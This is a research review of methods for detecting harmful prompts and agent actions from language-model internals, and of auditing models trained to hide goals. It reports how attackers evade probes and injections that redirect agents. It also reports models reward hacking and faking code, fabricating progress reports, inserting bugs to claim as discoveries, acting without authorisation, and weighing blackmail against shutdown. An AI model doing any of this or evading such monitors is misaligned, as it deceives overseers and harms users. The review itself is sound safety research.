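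The rule caused no false alarms on plain harmless questions, which is surprising because an ordinary helpful answer should also keep compliance in the lead. When Park and colleagues put harmless questions into the same format as the attacks, the rule wrongly stopped 46% of the answers. Also requiring a warning sign before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. The final logits therefore have a weakness similar to that of the entropy trend, because they react to a prompt's form as well as its content.

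Over the same five tokens, a classifier trained on hidden states from halfway through the model scored 0.80 on average across the four models, compared with 0.69 for S. But computing S requires only the final logits and two lists of words.

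## Agent logs: trained probes at shallow and deep layers

A trained probe can work even in layers that no lens can read, so someone has to choose its layer. The choice matters for agents, which are models that call tools such as an email program or a database, because an alarm has to come before the harmful action to be useful. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built TACIT, a detector that classifies logs of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. It works best about 60% of the way through the model and almost as well at the end.

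### How TACIT reads a log

A log contains the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results. The simplest version of TACIT works as follows:

1. Feed the whole log to a general-purpose model, such as Qwen3-4B, without generating any text.
2. At one layer, take the hidden state at the last token and the average hidden state over all tokens. Each has 2,560 entries in Qwen3-4B, so together they form a vector x of 5,120 numbers.
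3. Rescale each number by its average and spread in the training data.
4. Compute a probability from learned weights u and a learned constant c, and flag the log if it is above 0.5:

probability of unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u·x + c)))

Training fits only these 5,121 numbers and leaves the model itself unchanged.

TACIT usually evaluates an agent's log using the hidden states of a different model that reads it. One set of logs came from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. For these logs, TACIT assesses the written record, as a human reviewer would, and can't reveal what the agents were computing.

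The data are 9,487 logs from six benchmarks, 42% of them unsafe. Some unsafe logs contain an openly harmful request or answer. In others, every message looks innocent, but the agent does something that nobody authorised, such as paying an invoice that the user only wanted reviewed. In the AgentDojo logs, which involve prompt injections, a log counts as unsafe only if the agent carried out the injected task. A detector that flags logs because they contain injected text will raise false alarms on agents that ignored it.

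### Comparison with guard models

The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate model trained to read text and write a verdict. Jiao and Anderson tested two guards for ordinary content and one, AgentDoG, for agent logs. They also trained Qwen3-4B itself on the same logs as TACIT to write "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe logs.

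| Detector | TACIT trained on all six benchmarks | Tested benchmark left out of TACIT's training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B trained to write a verdict | 84.2 | not tested |
| TACIT, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, many layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The guards' scores differ slightly between the columns only because the test logs differ. TACIT's large lead in the first column shrinks to a few points in the second, so most of the lead came from training on the same benchmarks. On TraceSafe, the one-layer probe fell from 77.5 to 41.7 when its training data excluded that benchmark, and random guessing would score about 50. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reading model, the one-layer probe averaged 58.3 on benchmarks excluded from its training data, which is worse than AgentDoG.

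The comparison with a fine-tuned model is fairer because both detectors learned from the same labels. The many-layer version of TACIT scored 2.0 points higher than the fine-tuned model on Qwen3-4B and 0.4 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B. Reading hidden states was therefore about as accurate as training the whole model, and it required far less training.

### A difference that the verdict misses

Jiao and Anderson also tested whether the guards' hidden states contain information missing from their verdicts. They used 180 pairs of logs that differ only in the description of the tool that the agent calls. In one pair, the tool logs in to Twitter. The safe version explains its two inputs, "username" and "password", while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and explains neither.

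Each guard's output score, the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", ranked the unsafe log above its partner no more often than chance. A direction fitted to the hidden states ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models, with the best results in intermediate layers. As a control, Jiao and Anderson made the same kind of edit to a tool that the agent never called, and accuracy fell to 54%.

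The probe clearly detects a difference that can't be found by comparing the scores for the output words "unsafe" and "safe". In the final layer, the fitted direction was almost at right angles to the difference between the rows of W_U for those words. It is less clear whether the direction represents danger. All the pairs differ in the same way, so the direction could indicate only that the tool in use has a poor description, which the guards may never have learned to treat as unsafe.

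### Stopping at layer 22

In Qwen3-4B, the one-layer probe's macro-F1 on validation data rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 in layer 22 of 36, and fell to 79.0 in the final layer. This 1.9-point drop is within the margin of error on the probe's test score, so the final layer is at most slightly worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was 16 of 32.

Further training can move this peak. After Jiao and Anderson trained the two models to write a verdict on whether a log is safe, probes worked best at layer 33 of 36 in one model and layer 32 of 32 in the other. This training apparently keeps information about the log's safety available until the end of the network.

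The many-layer version selects the most useful entries from each layer, joins them and trains a classifier on the result. It then averages several such classifiers. Using only layers up to 22, it scored 85.3, compared with 86.2 for the full model. Its advantage over the one-layer probe may come as much from averaging as from using many layers, because an average of several simpler probes scored 85.4.

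Since TACIT never writes text, an operator can delete the 14 layers after layer 22. This should save 14/36, or 39%, of the computation in the layers, though Jiao and Anderson calculated this figure without timing the shortened model. The full version takes 40 milliseconds per log, so the deletion would save at most about 16 milliseconds. Skipping layers made answers less safe in the SafeDepth experiments, but that can't happen here because the reading model doesn't produce answers.

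If a monitor reads the hidden states of the agent itself, a shallow reading saves computation only when an alarm stops the run, because the agent otherwise has to run its later layers to write its next action.

### Why studies disagree about the best depth

Other studies from 2026 seem to contradict this. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports an AUROC of about 0.9 in both early and final layers. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) describe a harm signal that grows steadily from layer 8 to layer 32. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured and which prompts they compared.

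Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, HERALD, finds a direction at each layer that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, accounting for the variation within each group. It then computes the cosine between this direction and the hidden state at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine for harmful prompts was close to zero in the first eight layers and rose to about 0.4 by the last layer. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero throughout.

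The cosine can grow while accuracy falls. Suppose harmful prompts have an average cosine of 0.05 at layer 8, harmless ones average 0, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The averages are five standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is above 0.999. If the harmful average rises to 0.4 by layer 32 and the harmless average stays at 0, but the standard deviation rises to 0.2, the averages are only two standard deviations apart and the AUROC falls to 0.92.

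HERALD's F1 scores show how much accuracy actually changes with depth:

| Layers used | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Probes on the early layers score about four points lower than those on the middle layers, and the middle and late layers differ by less than a point. This pattern is much closer to TACIT's curve than to a steady rise. The score for the best single layer is probably a little too high, because Mohammad and Bayazıt chose that layer after seeing the results.

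The choice of examples explains why probes on early layers can look as good as probes on late ones. *Learning to Stay Safe* took its harmful examples from prompts written to test models' safety and its harmless ones from general instructions and school maths problems, so the two sets are easy to tell apart by topic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, while a probe at layer 8 reached only 0.643. The layer 8 probe did better, at 0.866, when separating two sets of harmless prompts. It was mainly detecting topic, so it would have looked like a good safety monitor on a dataset where topic and harm go together.

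The depth at which a probe works well also depends on what it is trained to detect, even within one model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on the same group of fine-tuned models. Probes for the models' self-assessments had an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. Probes for harmful behaviour had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.95 and did best around layers 32 to 48, in the middle of the models.

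There is reasonable agreement that probes for harmful prompts and answers should read past the early layers. David and Fomin read their models at about two-thirds of the depth because harmful and harmless inputs were easiest to separate there. Reading deeper loses little accuracy. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a detector that used only the final layer scored an AUROC of 0.9648 on harmful answers, and adding two more layers raised this to 0.9677. The extra layers helped more with detecting hallucinations, or made-up facts, raising the score from 0.775 to 0.796.

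Some evidence also suggests that the middle layers affect behaviour most. Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction from Llama's hidden state at one layer while the model read jailbreaks that it normally refused. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61% when they removed it at the layer where the cosine rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, but stayed at 88% or above when they removed it at layer 4 or 30.

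### Rewording and deliberate attacks

The layer where detection peaks on ordinary test data can still have weaknesses. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural network on each layer of seven models. In Qwen3-4B, detection was poor before the first layer, rose sharply after it, and became more stable with depth. The early success is easy to explain, because the harmful half of the training data described explicit images and the harmless half described scenes at home.

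No layer was reliable for detecting harmful prompts under every kind of rewording. When an opening framed a harmful prompt as fiction, the prompt was still detectable from the early layers of Qwen3-4B, but mostly not from the final layers. Text added at the end of a prompt mainly disrupted detection from the intermediate layers in some models.

Liu and colleagues therefore built a detector, Sentinel, that combines five to eight layers from different depths. In Qwen3-4B, these ranged from layer 3 to layer 31. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Sentinel was right 91% of the time, compared with 67% for HiddenDetect. But accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. On another dataset, Sentinel had an accuracy of 84% in Qwen3-4B but an AUROC of only 0.60.

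Combining layers also made evasion harder. Liu and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the detector and used an algorithm to search for a string of tokens that would hide a harmful prompt. The attack always succeeded against a single layer, taking 13 steps on average, but it succeeded at most 58% of the time against the combined detector within 500 steps. Changes that fooled the early layers often made the later ones more likely to flag the prompt. A 58% success rate is still a serious threat. A stricter attack failed consistently, but it also had to keep the hidden states close to those of a refused prompt, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

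Probing a deeper layer does not by itself protect against prompts that an attacker has adapted. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the layer-16 probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adapted ones. The layer-8 probe blocked 21 of the plain prompts and none of the adapted ones.

Detection can get worse on new data even without an attacker. HERALD's F1 on the HarmBench prompts in Llama was 97.6 after training on one large collection, but 84.9 after training on another. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of each jailbreak lowered its score on another dataset from 86.3 to 81.5. Taking the highest cosine over all layers limited that drop to about two points, but lowered the score on unmodified prompts by 0.4 points.

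### Computation, delay and labels

When a model is already running, probing it is almost free. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the example of a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B. With 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the probe needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate guard takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Reading fewer layers would save only part of an already negligible amount of computation, and it made detection worse in the paper's tests. Extra layers add noticeable overhead only if the detector is a sizeable network, as in *SingProbe Technical Report*, where more layers meant more memory and delay.

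Published delays depend on what the researchers timed. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), the probes took less than a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate text. The probes ran alongside the model, so they added no noticeable delay and could stop an answer partway through. TACIT's 40 milliseconds include running a separate model over the log. On the same logs, AgentDoG took 53 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard took 215. They took longer because guard models also have to generate their verdicts as text.

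Labelling is often the larger part of the work. HERALD reached an F1 of 79.6 in Llama with 100 labelled prompts per class and 84.1 with 1,000. The full training set added only about two more points. TACIT trained its probes on roughly 5,700 logs at a time. The labels mark each log only as safe or unsafe as a whole, so a detector can't learn from them which step went wrong.

### Finding the reason for an alarm

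TACIT returns a probability without an explanation. Jiao and Anderson traced its decisions to individual entries of the hidden state and found that 23 of the 2,560 accounted for half of the score difference in the tool-description pairs. For harmful content, 16 entries, mostly different ones, accounted for half. This shows that the probe handles the two kinds of risk separately, but a list of entry numbers doesn't explain a decision to a reviewer.

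HERALD adds a curve that shows at which layer the harm score first rises. On average, it first rose at layer 7 for jailbreaks, 14 for direct harmful requests and 19 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt consider these curves useful for audits, but the curves don't show what the model represented as harmful. The early rise for jailbreaks may be due more to their unusual form than to their content.

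For an agent's log, it is more helpful to know where the score rises. Jiao and Anderson applied TACIT to longer and longer portions of a log in which a user asked for a note about a budget. The note contained an instruction to email a week of the user's search history to an outside address, and the agent obeyed. TACIT's score was 0.31 after the user's request and rose to 0.98 once the agent had searched for the note, well before it sent the email. A reviewer could go straight to that part of the log.

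In a second log, a patient asked for help with the settings of a brain implant, and the agent changed them without permission. TACIT scored the patient's request 0.81 before the agent acted. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the agent at that point, even if the agent had been about to ask for permission. Jiao and Anderson leave the timing of alarms to future work because studying it requires labels for individual steps.

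### A million cases with 100 harmful ones

Most of these tests contain far more harmful cases than a real monitor would see. Suppose that 100 cases in a million are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It produces 90 true alarms. The other 999,900 cases produce 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

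A reviewer would have to read about 112 alarms to find one harmful case. Catching all 100 harmful cases would raise the share only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 31% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |

HERALD's false-alarm rate is close to the one in the first row. In Llama, it flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts on average and 5.3% in a set of ordinary instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its thresholds to block 0.1% of a collection of real conversations. The false-alarm rate in *SingProbe Technical Report* was at most 0.02%. Detectors usually catch a smaller share of harmful cases as the threshold gets stricter, so the 90% in the table may be too high for the lower rows.

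A detector with a good macro-F1 can still raise mostly false alarms when unsafe logs are rare. On data with TACIT's mix of safe and unsafe logs, a detector that catches 85% of the unsafe logs and whose alarms are correct 85% of the time has a macro-F1 of 87, about the same as TACIT's best result. It flags 11% of the safe logs. If only 100 of a million logs were unsafe, it would raise about 109,000 false alarms and 85 true ones.

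The false-alarm rate also depends on who uses the system. The probes that Tsatsos tested flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If such prompts made up 1% of the million cases, the probes would raise 2,900 to 4,200 false alarms on these alone. Tsatsos advises anyone who deploys such a probe to reset its threshold and measure false alarms on their own data.

An operator could pass every flagged case to a slower, more accurate detector. If the second detector confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and 100 false ones remain from the first row of the table, so 45% of the remaining alarms are right. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The 300 adapted prompts that got past the probes at both layer 8 and layer 16 show that two probes on the same model may make the same mistakes.

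## Models trained to hide a goal: what decoded words reveal to auditors

Jiao and Anderson could check their probes against labelled logs, but no such labels exist for a deployed model's hidden goals. Researchers therefore train a model, called a model organism, to have a particular goal or secret, then look for signs of it in the readouts. The Jacobian lens revealed two implanted goals in such models. The logit lens helped auditors who already knew what kind of secret to expect, but hardly helped those who didn't.

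### A hidden goal that decodes to "reward" and "bias"

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers as human raters would. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to treat reward models as having certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide from users that it was doing so.

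Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to this model at the start of its responses, in the layers where the lens gives readable words. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 tokens on three kinds of prompt:

- neutral questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?"
- requests that touch on one of the biases, such as one for a banana bread recipe
- questions about the model itself

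Both words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often on the requests that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden goal. When the plain logit lens was applied to the trained model at the same positions, neither word was in its top 25. The words could have ranked 30th or 30,000th, so this result doesn't show how badly the logit lens failed.

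Checking fixed words at fixed positions, with another model for comparison, is a much better test than a striking example. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the hidden goal when they chose the two words. An auditor who didn't know it might have missed "reward" in their examples, where most of the other top tokens were words like "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

The words could also reflect the model's knowledge rather than its goal, since it had learned a lot about reward models and their biases and the baseline hadn't. A better comparison would be a model that had learned the same facts but had no inclination to exploit the biases. If "reward" and "bias" also appeared in its decoded words, the lens would be detecting the subject of the training.

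### Four stages of a model that cheats on code

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example with code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to do this, and which then also misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained. They compared four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model from different stages:

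| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words in the readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Almost none |
| Documents | Invented documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks | Clearly present |
| Coding | Then trial-and-error training on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | Strongest |
| Safety | Then safety training, which only partly corrected the misbehaviour | Weaker, but still present |

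The 40 test prompts were all ordinary coding requests. Half showed the model a test that its code had to pass, and the other half asked for a function for the user's own system and mentioned no test. For each prompt, the researchers counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and variants of these appeared in the top 10 decoded words. They counted at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" when they forced the response to begin with it, and across the first 20 tokens of the model's own response, where they took an average.

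The signal was strongest at the word "I". When a user asked for code to check credit card numbers, the baseline's readout there included "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts from the other three checkpoints included words such as "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately".

Gurnee and colleagues read this as a representation of deceptive intent. But the credit card request had no test to cheat on, so "secretly" was probably not part of a plan for that answer. The words distinguish a model with a history of cheating from one without, which helps an auditor decide whether to trust a model, but they don't show whether the next piece of code will contain a cheat.

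The documents checkpoint raises the same doubt as "reward" and "bias". It had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet gone through the coding training, and it already produced many of the words. Training on the documents may have changed the model's inclinations, or it may just have strengthened the association between coding and cheating.

The lens showed no signal in any checkpoint on prompts that weren't about coding. An auditor who asked only general questions would therefore have seen nothing wrong with a model that cheats on code.

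### Guessing a secret from decoded words

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether decoded words help someone who doesn't know the answer. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it, with three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in its prompt or training examples.
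- **An instruction.** The prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into seemingly random letters. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it.
- **The user's gender.** The model gives advice that fits a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received one prompt, the audited model's response and the type of secret to look for, and had to guess the secret. For some guesses, it also received information from inside the audited model. The logit lens provided up to 100 top tokens for the secret word, 10 for the instruction and 200 for the gender.

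Cywiński and colleagues read layer 32 of 42 for the secret word (76% of the way through the model), layer 50 of 80 for the instruction (63%) and layer 23 of 42 for the gender (55%). They also chose token positions to suit the secret, reading the word from the formatting tokens that open the model's turn and the gender from words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message.

The study compared the logit lens with several other methods. One ranks tokens by the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each token's input vector. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The auditor received either written descriptions of these features or the tokens most similar to them. Two other methods need no access to the model's internals. Prefilling starts the model's response with text such as "My secret is:",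 and user sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.

The table shows the percentage of the time the auditor correctly guessed the word or the gender. For the instruction, it shows how similar the best of five guesses was to the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Ordinary" prompts are everyday requests, and "direct" prompts are meant to make the model reveal its secret.

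| Information for the auditor | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 68 | 66 |
| Similar input vectors | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
| Autoencoder, tokens | 85 | 3 | 35 | 42 | 58 | 61 |
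| Prefilling | – | 4 | – | 96 | – | 95 |
| User sampling | – | 7 | – | 97 | – | 98 |

The logit lens doubled the auditor's success at guessing the secret word when the model was giving hints. It helped moderately with guessing the gender, where random guesses are right 50% of the time. It made guesses about the instruction slightly worse on ordinary prompts. The lens shows which tokens the model might output next, and after one piece of Base64, the next token is usually more Base64. Comparing hidden states with input vectors may work better in that case because it can pick up the concept at the current position.

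To check that the decoded words came from the secret, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor readouts from the original model, which had no secret. The auditor's success rate on the word then fell from 42% to 19%, below its rate with no readout. Irrelevant decoded words therefore make an auditor perform worse, because it tries to make sense of them.

Every method failed on direct questions about the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret often isn't in the hidden state. An auditor is more likely to read it while the model is doing a task that depends on it, such as composing a hint. This is a problem for anyone who wants to question a model about its goals and watch the readouts as it replies.

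For the other two secrets, prefilling and user sampling nearly always worked and needed no lens. Prefilling depended heavily on the exact wording, though. In preliminary tests on the gender secret, the success rate ranged from 45% to 88% across ten openings.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results for methods that use the model's internal states to find the secret word. They later found that training on so few examples had biased the hidden states towards the secret. They called the earlier results unrealistic and retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in. The same problem could affect other model organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which used both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, concludes that how well such methods work depends strongly on how researchers trained the model.

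### Fifty-six models and an auditor without a hint

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave auditors a harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from invented documents about the model, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. These combinations produced 56 models.

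The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten predictions, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The auditor made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool, which uses another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. The logit lens helped little on any type of model, and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Tools that use the model's internals did help on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Success on these models averaged 46.9% with five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these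 tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points on average.

The logit lens tool ran 50 fixed prompts and decoded layer 50, the same layer that Cywiński and colleagues used for the hidden instruction. It kept only positions where the KL divergence between the readout and the final output was above 12, a threshold that had worked best on 12 of the models. This filter is meant to find thoughts that the model drops before it answers. But the divergence is also large wherever the lens decodes to nonsense, so the filter can't separate suppressed thoughts from bad readouts.

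The logit lens probably did worse in AuditBench than on the secret word partly because the auditor had less information about what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor to look for a word and read the lens where that word was likely to appear, while the AuditBench agent had to work out what was wrong from general prompts. Some of the AuditBench behaviours also have no obvious word associated with them. For example, the lens might never show "deference" in a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong.

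Even with good evidence, the auditing agent didn't always reach the right answer. In the model that fakes coding solutions, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested whether the model faked solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues also saw agents ignore useful tools or follow false leads from noisy ones. A more capable auditor might do better with the same readouts. The tools did not include the Jacobian lens.

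It is unclear how these results apply to a model that developed a bad goal by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of what a model represents.

### Words from Claude's safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the Jacobian lens to production models in Anthropic's safety tests. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's assistant and read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. At the passage about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement it showed "threat" and "survival", and just before the model's reply it showed "threatening" and "murder". Early in the prompt, it also showed "fake" and "fictional".

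These words could alarm a reviewer, but the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. Anyone who reads those emails would notice that the affair gives the assistant leverage, whether or not they approve of using it. The lens gives an unordered list of concepts without showing how they relate, so "leverage" could be part of a plan or of a warning.

The decoded words for a fake scenario are stronger evidence because Gurnee and colleagues tested their effect on the model's behavior. They removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and about two dozen related tokens from the hidden states. The share of runs in which the output called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Representing the scenario as fake was therefore part of the reason the model had behaved well, though it still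 refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. The experiment didn't include runs with the same number of unrelated directions removed, which would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for research on language models and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding a research team. As the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model apparently took them for a prompt injection. It ignored them and reported made-up progress. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its own text mentioned any deception.

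Such examples are weaker evidence than the controlled tests because people selected them after seeing what the model did. Decoding ten words per token at each of 14 layers gives 280,000 entries for a 2,000-token transcript, and many of them will fit almost any story about the model's motives. To show that "panic" means something, an auditor would need to know how often it appears when the model finds a real bug.

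Gurnee and colleagues also ran a more systematic test. An automated investigator judged 18 claims about Opus 4.6's internal reasoning in six transcripts. With readouts from a single layer, it did about as well on four of the transcripts as an investigator with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes hidden states in sentences but needs much more compute. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, while the investigator with the autoencoder scored 10.0 and 9.9.

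The answers counted as correct, however, came from an earlier study that used the natural-language autoencoder. One answer was that the model had assumed a user was a Russian speaker before the message gave any hint of it. The lens showed no Russian-related words at that point, so the investigator disagreed and lost points. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder can produce false claims, so the investigator may have been right.

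### Concepts that take more than one token

The Jacobian lens never showed "blackmail" in the email test, because the word isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary. It showed "black" instead. A reader has to recognise this as the start of a longer word, and a keyword search for "blackmail" would miss it. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a newer version, the J++-lens, which estimates each layer's matrix differently but applies it in the same way, so it also returns single tokens.

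Some concepts may have no recognisable token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of models that split numbers into digits. Such a model probably has a direction for twenty-two but no single token for it.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word would come next. The lens averages the hidden states at the ends of these passages and computes a direction for the word w:

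t_w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the average for "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (2, 1). Without λ, the direction is (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4). The second number counts eight times as much as the first, even though the difference in its average is half as large.

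The template lens is a linear probe for "the model is about to say this word". On the email test, it gave "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens gave "black". On 126 questions with an unspoken middle step, it did about equally well whether the step took one token or four, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the step got longer. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and some words rank high in many transcripts for no apparent reason. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary in advance.

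Another method, the oracle lens, produces whole phrases. At the end of one of the emails, it produced "blackmail him by revealing", which is more informative about what the model is considering than "leverage" is. The method requires training two additional models, and its phrases account for only 31% of the variation in the hidden states.

### Behaviour that leaves no readable words

A model can use information without any word for it appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave models a passage in British spelling and asked for the next word. The models continued with "colour", so they were using information about the dialect, but its name appeared at few or no positions. When the researchers asked which dialect it was, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage.

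The Jacobian lens seems to show concepts that the model has to pass on for flexible uses, such as answering a question. Routine processing can happen without them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also become routine if training rewards it often enough. A model that has cheated on thousands of coding tasks may no longer need to represent "cheat" to do so. In their test, the lens still showed such words in the cheating model after its coding training, but a longer training run could have a different result.

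For these reasons, they don't claim that monitoring the readouts is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must show up in them. They recommend using the lens, which takes little compute, to flag transcripts for review alongside other methods. The outside reviewer expects it to be moderately useful in audits but wouldn't be surprised if it were no help in a particular investigation.

Words missing from a readout are more informative when researchers have shown that they appear under other conditions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words related to falsehood in Jacobian lens readouts. These words appeared well above their normal rate when the original model read a false statement. A model conditioned to accept statements in a marked part of its prompt treated false statements there much like true ones. Because the lens could detect disbelief in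 the original model, the missing words are reasonable evidence that the conditioned model no longer registered the statements as false.

### Word lists and ordinary conversations

An automated monitor needs a list of words to look for. If researchers write the list after seeing a model misbehave, it may work on that model but fail on others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reduces this risk by testing several lists of different sizes, including Anthropic's list and a control list.

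It is also unclear how often suspicious words appear when nothing is wrong. The baseline model in the cheating test showed almost no deception words, but it was tested on only 40 prompts. Even if it had shown none, the true rate could be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence), which is far too high for a system that handles millions of requests. None of the prompts asked for a fraud detector or a spy story, where "fake" and "secretly" would be harmless.

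Gurnee and colleagues found that "disclaimer" and "fictional" also often ranked high in harmless conversations where Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character assigned by its system prompt. They also built a score to measure whether a model represents its situation as a test. The score is the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words.

The researchers computed the score at the start of the model's turns in test transcripts of Opus 4.6. The natural-language autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 such positions, and the score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that caught half of the 198 would also flag about 6,500 other positions.

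The evaluations' scores were also compared with those of real conversations and coding sessions inside Anthropic. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher than the coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than the conversations. In the other six, either the model didn't suspect a test, or it did but these two words didn't stand out.
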